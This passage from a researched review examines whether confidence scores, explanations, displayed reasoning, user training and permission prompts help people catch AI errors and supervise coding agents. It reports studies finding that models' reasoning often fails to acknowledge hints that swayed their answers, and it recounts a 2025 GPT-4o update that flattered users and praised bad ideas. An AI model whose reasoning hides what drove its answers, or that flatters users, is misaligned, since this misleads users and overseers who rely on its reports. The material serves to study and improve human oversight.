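Nearly all the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. How much they overestimated their accuracy, how readily they adopted a doctor's opinion and the size of the calibration gap all depended on their training and may be different in newer models. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so their models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, much less often than a current chatbot would be on ordinary questions.

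Findings about how people read a display are more likely to last. The mammography experiment did not use a real AI system, so better models do not make its results out of date. Longer explanations increased users' confidence for all three models that Steyvers tested. A single score will also remain unhelpful to a user who has to choose among seven diagnoses.

If AI suggestions were more accurate, misplaced trust would lead to fewer mistakes overall, but it could also be harder to notice. In the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. At that error rate, inexperienced radiologists would read about 62 per cent of mammograms correctly. If only 1 per cent of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would read about 79 per cent correctly. They would still misread four out of five of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong,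 and because its errors would be so rare, they would have even less reason to look for them.

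## Do explanations and displayed reasoning help people catch errors?

Most experiments have not found that explanations help people catch an AI system's errors, but a few have found conditions in which they do. Many designers expect explanations to help people judge the system's suggestions, and regulators have recommended them as a safeguard. For example, a radiologist who sees only a suggested category has to judge it from the scan alone. If the screen also showed why the system chose that category, the radiologist could in theory accept the suggestion when the reason was good and reject it when it was not.

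### Showing people the whole calculation

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a statistical model. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some people could see its formula, which in the two-fact version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. Almost all the predictions were the same across versions.

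People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though following them exactly would have made their own estimates more accurate on average.

A harder test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds the same amount for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised the prediction by $700,000, making it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not, although the formula showed where the error came from.

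Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and two of the experiments support this. A visible formula no longer made people's corrections worse when they estimated every price before seeing the model, or when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning also improved their estimates, so telling people about the apartment helped more than showing them the formula.

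### Explaining one answer at a time

Most AI explanations cover a single answer rather than the whole model. Earlier studies had found that these explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they do not understand the explanation.

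Bansal and his co-authors therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

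On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

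Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from deliberately biased models. About half the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

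Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this.

| AI predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations may have reduced the harm from the biased predictions by about two points, but this difference could easily be chance. The trial was too imprecise to rule out a benefit of seven points, though even that would not have made up for the harm.

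Other medical results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 per cent, not a significant further gain. But *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found a benefit for members of the public reading radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's mistake moved them towards the right answer.

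### Why explanations often fail

An explanation can be just as persuasive when the answer is wrong. In Bansal's study, the AI explained a positive verdict on a review by highlighting positive text, which even a negative review may contain. A reader could stop at a highlighted first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. The study also tested highlighting the best evidence for both verdicts whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow the AI in those cases but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

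Checking an explanation can also take as much effort as doing the task. If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the loss from accepting a wrong answer, is greater than the value of the time it takes. For a mistake that costs $10, a check is worth up to $2 of a person's time if the AI is wrong one time in five, but only 10 cents if it is wrong one time in 100. People who accept answers unchecked may therefore be making a reasonable choice, and an explanation will change that choice only if it makes checking easier.

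Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea with mazes. A simulated AI told people which exit to take and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some people, the screen highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, where following the highlighted path was much quicker than finding a route, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which took more effort to follow, did not help. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for correct ones.

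*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

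The mazes were also unusually easy to check, because every wrong answer came with a visible break in the path. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis may have no obvious flaw. For many predictions, such as whether someone will commit another crime, nobody can verify the answer at the time.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, and it identified the right ingredient to replace 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people correctly picked the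 ingredient to remove.

| What people saw | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation after choosing, clicking or waiting | 57% | 27% |

People who had to choose, click or wait caught more of the AI's errors than people who saw its suggestions immediately. They were hardly more accurate overall, though, because they also followed fewer of its correct suggestions. On meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that having to choose works better than having to wait.

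Having doctors answer first also had a drawback in Everett's trial, where the AI was more accurate than they were. Answering first is most useful when the AI is often wrong on cases that people can judge for themselves.

Designers can also make checking faster by showing people the relevant evidence. In an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who were shown the most relevant passages to check against did about as well as those who had only the full document, and worked faster. Others saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, which gave them another AI judgement to evaluate. They were also quick, but they relied on the explanation too much and were less accurate.

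Links to sources also make checking easier, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people given such links in experiments looked closely at the sources.

### Reasoning text and its summaries

Many language models now write a long text working through a problem before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, looks like an ideal explanation because the model produces it on the way to the answer. But users do not always see it. DeepSeek makes the raw text of its R1 model available, while *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries.

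Even the raw reasoning text may leave out what influenced the answer. To measure this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

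Young ran similar tests on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same texts gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

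How often the models acknowledged a hint's influence also depended on the type of hint. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, they did so only 53.9 per cent of the time. If a doctor's opinion sways the AI, as happened in Everett's trial, the doctor might therefore find no sign of this in the model's reasoning. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

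The final answer usually leaves out more than the reasoning does. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. A text can mention a hint without acknowledging that it changed the answer, so these figures are not directly comparable with the acknowledgement rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes how some models settle on an answer early and then continue to produce reasoning. A reader who checks the later steps would be checking text that had no effect on the answer.

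### Do readers catch mistakes in the reasoning?

Palod and his co-authors tested whether reasoning text helps people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

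| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Raw reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this for the one-sided argument, but people who saw the raw reasoning accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

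People's impressions of the explanations were a poor guide to how the model had worked. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the raw reasoning. But a different model had written that argument after R1 had answered.

The layout of reasoning text may also affect how well people catch errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for planted mistakes in reasoning text that GPT-5 had produced in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of correct texts. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1 per cent of the time and wrongly reported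 an error in 19.2 per cent of correct texts. The formats also differed in length and wording, so layout alone may not explain the result. Each faulty text contained one clear mistake, and people knew to look for it, so ordinary users would probably catch fewer mistakes.

People miss some flaws in an AI's reasoning much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a situation in a picture, together with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When it contradicted itself, 69 per cent said yes, as did 66 per cent when it included invented details, but only 39 per cent did when an important step was missing. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5 per cent reported an error. People also caught fewer errors when the text sounded confident.

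Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and his co-authors examined real reasoning from six models. An unacknowledged hint is probably harder to notice than a missing step, because the argument can be complete without it. A reader could check every step, find no errors, and still not know that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

### What users can infer from displayed reasoning

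Raw reasoning can help a user find a mistake, such as a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicts the question. But a mistake in the reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong. Palod and co-authors cite research that found only a loose connection between correct reasoning and correct answers.

Displayed reasoning that mentions an inappropriate influence gives the user good reason to distrust the answer, but the user learns much less when the reasoning mentions none. Suppose a user's opinion changes a model's answer in half of all cases, and the reasoning never mentions an influence that did not exist. If the reasoning mentions a real influence 40 per cent of the time, there is still about a 38 per cent chance that the opinion changed the answer when the reasoning does not mention it. If it mentions a real influence 90 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 9 per cent.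 Users rarely know how often their model's reasoning mentions real influences.

A summary of a model's reasoning is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than the raw text is. If the summary does not mention an influence, the user cannot tell whether the raw text did. If a step looks wrong, the mistake may be only in the summary.

Either kind of text can still give users claims to check elsewhere, such as a calculation to repeat or a quotation to look up. For this purpose, as Fok and Weld argue, it hardly matters whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A correct calculation is just as useful if the model wrote it after reaching its answer. An accurate description matters more to someone who reads the reasoning to check whether the model is misbehaving. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that raw reasoning can be useful for this monitoring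 even when it is incomplete.

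## Does knowing how a system works lead to better use?

Explaining an AI system's individual answers seldom helps people catch its mistakes. Another approach is to teach people about the system before they use it, as airlines do with pilots. The difficulty is deciding what to teach. A listener with only a functional mental model of a music service knows how to use it, for example by rating a song highly to get more songs like it. A listener with a structural model also knows how the service decides which songs are alike.

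### Teaching people how a music recommender works

People can often manage with a functional model until something goes wrong. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) point out in *Tell Me More?* that knowing how to use a computer does not enable someone to fix one that won't turn on. They tested whether structural knowledge helps with a milder problem, a radio station that plays the wrong music.

In the experiment, 62 people used an internet radio program that chose songs for them and let them correct its choices. About half had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The others had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the program worked, such as how it judged two artists to be similar. Knowing this could help, because a rare word like "Merseybeat" steered the program better than a common one like "oldies". Everyone then used the program as they liked for five days.

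The extra teaching improved people's understanding of the program. Those who received it scored higher on a quiz about how to get the results they wanted, both immediately and five days later. Neither group's scores changed significantly over the five days, so using the program did not make up for the missing lesson. But the people without the lesson became more confident in their understanding, rating it 5.25 out of 7 on average, up from 4.5 and almost the same as the other group's 5.3.

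It is less clear whether the lesson led to better results. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in their answers. The lesson may also have made people more confident with computers in general. Of the 30 people who received it, 22 became more confident, compared with 16 of the 32 who did not receive it.

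In a follow-up study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied how truthful and complete the teaching was. They gave 17 people written explanations of why another recommender had picked each song. The recommender actually combined 100 sets of rules. Some people saw a sample of those rules, while others saw a simplified account in which a single feature, such as loudness, decided everything.

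People who received truthful and complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding. Some of the worst scores came from people whose explanations were truthful but left out much of the process. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the simplified account, and one of them could not see why the program kept going back to loudness. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best, but they count against the common assumption that a simple explanation is always the safest choice. People who understood the program better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

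### A writing assistant that made mistakes

A music recommender has no right answers, so these studies could not show whether structural knowledge helps people notice errors. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Each person had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever they pressed a key. The researchers had the assistant put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

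Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generated the suggestions and how the assistant filtered them. Rismani and her co-authors expected the longer video to help people avoid the mistakes, and a pilot with eight people had supported this. In the pilot, 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by those who learned how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22 per cent for the others. In the main experiment, the difference went in the opposite direction.

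| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Suggestions with mistakes accepted per 300 words | About 2 | About 3 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Share of the letter that people typed themselves | 61% | 58% |

The finished letters of people who saw the longer video also had more errors, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider moderate, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.25. The evidence on ease of use is weaker, because that difference, 0.60 standard deviations, did not pass the stricter test the researchers used to account for comparing several ratings at once.

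There are other reasons for caution. Two-thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42 per cent of those who saw the long one. When the researchers allowed for this, the difference in how many flawed suggestions the groups accepted was no longer statistically significant. Both groups also picked flawed suggestions much less often than the 40 per cent or so expected by chance. Two researchers who rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no significant difference between the groups.

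Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have led people to trust it too much. One possible reason is that people learned from the lesson, correctly, that the assistant filtered its suggestions. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, not bad grammar, but someone could easily have taken "filtered" to mean "checked". The video does not seem to have mentioned that many of the suggestions would contain mistakes, which was the most important fact about the assistant for this task.

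The experiment therefore shows that people can learn accurate facts about how a system works without getting better at catching its errors. It does not show that structural knowledge is harmful in general. The reversal between the pilot and the main study is also a reason to be cautious about small experiments, including the one with 17 music listeners.

### Learning where a system fails

People deciding whether to accept an AI's answer mostly need to know when the system is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". A doctor might know nothing about a program's code but still learn that it is unreliable for young patients with low blood pressure.

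Researchers used an online game to study how people learn which cases an AI gets wrong. Players had to say whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept the answer of an AI called Marvin, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting its answer is worth 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80 per cent. If the AI was right exactly 80 per cent of the time, a player who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning which objects it got wrong.

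This was easier when the errors were simpler and more regular. Players did better when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. When Marvin failed only on objects of a certain kind, players' choices improved with practice, though more slowly if it sometimes got those objects right. When it failed on 85 per cent of those objects and 15 per cent of all the others, players hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in each round.

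Players took time to learn even a simple pattern. In one game Marvin failed on every small circle. One player first learned to reject its answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Players also did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Adding details to a screen may therefore make the system's failures harder to predict.

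Real users would probably find this harder than the players did. Players saw the result after every choice, which happens in few workplaces, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers instead test a system, measure how well it does on particular groups of cases, and tell users the results. Telling the writing assistant's users in one sentence that two in five suggestions contained a mistake might have been more useful than five extra minutes of video, though nobody has tested this.

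### When an update breaks what people have learned

When a developer updates a system, what people have learned about its failures can become wrong, even if the new version is better overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the invented example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and goes on trusting the predictions for them.

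They measure this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of every 100 cases, and its users have learned exactly which 80. They accept its answers on those and work out the other 20 themselves. The table uses the payments from the game to compare two updates that both raise accuracy to 85 per cent.

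| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 cases that users trust | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Right on the other 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility with the old version | | 100% | 87.5% |
| Earnings per 100 cases for users who keep their old habits | $3.20 | $3.20 | $1.20 |

Update B fixes 15 old errors but adds 10 new ones, all in cases where users have stopped checking. Users earn 280 cents (70 × 4) and lose 160 cents (10 × 16), so the more accurate AI costs them more than half their income until they notice the change. This loss could not be predicted from the AI's accuracy alone.

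The researchers tested a similar change with an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through a 150-round game. Players whose update introduced new kinds of error did worse than players who had no update, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again. An update that only removed errors improved players' results.

Training programs in the ordinary way does little to prevent such problems. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better but were only 40 to 76 per cent compatible with the earlier ones.

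Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors during training. A program normally learns by reducing a measure of its errors, *L*. The researchers had it reduce *L* + *λD* instead, where *D* counts only errors on examples that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much these errors matter. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Beyond that, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy.

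### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was also a new version of a system its users already knew. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly it without simulator training. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could tilt part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

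MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wings met the air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Experience with older 737s could mislead pilots of the 737 MAX, even if they understood the older aircraft correctly. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from tilting the tail to push the nose down, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS.

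Boeing assumed that pilots would not need to know about MCAS to deal with a failure. It expected them to see the tail moving when it shouldn't, recognise a problem they had trained for, and switch off the motor that moved it. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the failed sensor that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to make sense of all of these at once, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

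Better information might have helped the Lion Air crew, but it was not enough to prevent the second crash. By then, Boeing and the FAA had sent out instructions for dealing with the problem. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. Power to the motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act, which protects even pilots who have forgotten the training.

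### An update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It acknowledged that the update had also made the model more likely to reinforce people's doubts and anger and to encourage impulsive decisions. Its tests before release, including a trial with a small group of users, had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

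Nobody knows how many people acted on the flattery. But some users may have learned to treat ChatGPT's approval of a plan as a modest sign of quality, and for them that approval now meant much less, though the screen looked the same as before. This resembles Update B, except that most requests for advice have no single right answer, so a developer can't simply count correct ones. A developer could still test compatibility by collecting bad plans that the old model criticised and checking how many the new model also criticises.

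Frequent updates to a system also weaken the case for teaching people about it only once. Rismani and colleagues recommend helping people update their mental models as they use a system, for example with short explanations or signs of uncertainty beside particular outputs. Experiments with confidence scores and explanations have shown that these measures have problems too.

### Measuring what people believe

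All these findings depend on finding out what people believe about a system, and researchers have no agreed way to do this. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, lists methods that include interviews, asking people to think aloud, comprehension quizzes, tests of whether people can predict a system's behaviour, and drawings. Each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

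The studies of music and writing may disagree partly because they measured different kinds of understanding. The 2012 music quiz tested whether people knew which action would bring about a result, such as getting the station to play more artists like the Beatles, so people with good scores knew something they could use in their task. The writing quiz mostly tested facts, such as whether the assistant filtered its suggestions. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing that the suggestions might contain mistakes, which they needed to know for their task.

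In Bansal's game, the researchers inferred players' beliefs from their actions. This avoids the problem of people who can recite facts but not use them, but a player who rejects a correct answer may either misunderstand where Marvin fails or just be unwilling to risk 16 cents. Winning can also improve understanding, as well as result from it. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* describes a word-guessing game with an AI partner in which people who won more often had better estimates of the AI's abilities, but this does not show which came first.

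AI agents make measurement harder because they can do so many things that researchers cannot ask about them all. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in a file called .gitignore. That list tells Git, a program that records changes to code, which files to leave out of its records, but it does not by itself stop other programs from reading them. A programmer who believes it does might let the agent send passwords to an outside company. The programmer might never mention this belief in an interview about how the agent works, because it seems too obvious. A researcher would be more likely to discover it by asking which files the agent will read if told to look through the whole folder, but would first have to suspect that programmers might get this wrong.

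## Do permission prompts keep people in charge of AI agents?

Many AI agents ask a person to approve an action before carrying it out. This permission prompt could help even a user who knows little about how the agent works, because it shows the exact action the agent is about to take. But it protects only users who read it and understand what the action would do.

### What users see and what they can set

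An agent may show the user a plan to approve before starting work, then ask about individual actions and report its progress. Users can often choose how much the agent does without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main choices in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers.

| Setting | What happens when the agent is about to run a command |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user has to approve the command |
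| Standing rule | The command runs without a prompt if it is of a type the user has allowed in advance |
| Auto mode | A separate AI check blocks the command if it looks dangerous and the user has not clearly authorised it |
| Sandbox | The command runs in an isolated area, which limits the damage it can do |
| Bypass | The command runs without a prompt or a check |

Some actions never need approval. Claude Code reads files without a permission prompt, because reading does not change them. A programmer who wrongly believes the agent cannot read a file of passwords would therefore get no prompt to correct that belief.

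Permission settings mostly determine when an agent asks for approval, but what it can do also depends on the account it uses. An agent working through an engineer's account can usually change anything the engineer can.

### First-time users

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people, most of whom often used chatbots, try an agent for the first time. Each person did two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Manus or OpenAI's Operator. Both show the screen of the computer the agent is controlling and have a "Take Over" function that lets the user take control of that computer and later hand it back.

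People liked the agents and generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. But they often misunderstood what the agents needed from them. When Operator reached the Google Slides login page, it asked users to take over. They only needed to sign in, but some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Others typed only the first step of a task, expecting to add the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task.

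Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked the agent. When this happened, Operator usually froze without showing an error message. Some users did not realise that anything had failed, and others blamed their own computer or lack of knowledge.

Showing more information did not solve the problem. Manus displayed a detailed log of its work, but people struggled to find the important steps among many that looked alike. Some asked for a pause or stop button. Users could send Manus new instructions while it was working, but some missed the message saying so, and others worried that a new instruction would make the agent lose its progress.

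The study was small, and OpenAI has since made Operator part of ChatGPT. Newer agents may get stuck less often, but even with a better model, people cannot supervise an agent unless the screen shows whether it is working, waiting for an answer or stuck.

### What experienced users do

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, based on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

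Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of people. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session. Manual approval was also the default, so some people may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but only later learned how to turn them off.

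The interruptions are also weak evidence of safety. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures do not measure how many harmful actions people stopped.

Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval for an action. Stopping to ask helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently mistaken.

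A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 about one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. A person can read a log of that work afterwards, but by then some of the actions may be impossible to undo.

### Approving 97 per cent of prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of prompts about individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic concludes that many people approve actions out of habit.

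The approval rate cannot show this by itself, because most of the actions were probably safe. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who correctly judges the safety of every action will approve 99.9 per cent of them. The high rejection rate for plans does not show that people were catching dangers either, because a user may reject a safe plan when a different approach would suit the project better.

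Still, plans are probably easier to judge than individual prompts. A plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted, and they need to do this only occasionally. A prompt may show one technical command out of hundreds. Anthropic writes that programmers can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Spending 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take 50 minutes. But approving a plan does not rule out harm, because the agent may hit a problem halfway through and try something the plan did not mention.

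### Rules that allow more than they seem to

Standing rules reduce the number of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run programs and change files. Five per cent had allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had allowed any command that runs code in a language such as Python.

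The Python rule is almost as broad as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to another computer. A user might think the rule only lets the agent run the project's own scripts. Anthropic does not specify whether the 43 per cent is a share of all active users or only of those with a rule. If it covers only those with a rule, about 21 per cent of all users had such a rule.

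A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which shows no prompts. People who choose this mode probably know that the agent won't ask for their approval. Someone with a rule that lets Python commands run without a prompt may be more likely to misunderstand the risk, because prompts still appear for other commands and suggest that the agent asks before doing anything serious.

The effect of these rules also depends on the mode. Auto mode ignores the very broad ones so that its check can examine the commands they cover, but they stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Suppose a user with a Python rule leaves auto mode before a delicate job to approve each step personally. Python commands will now run without a prompt or a check, so the user has less protection than before. Degani and Heymann's method of comparing a machine with its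 user's expectations could find this problem before anyone encountered it.

Claude Code can also change modes without a command from the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. This change is easier to notice than the mode changes that surprised airline pilots, because the user sees it at the next prompt.

### One dangerous command

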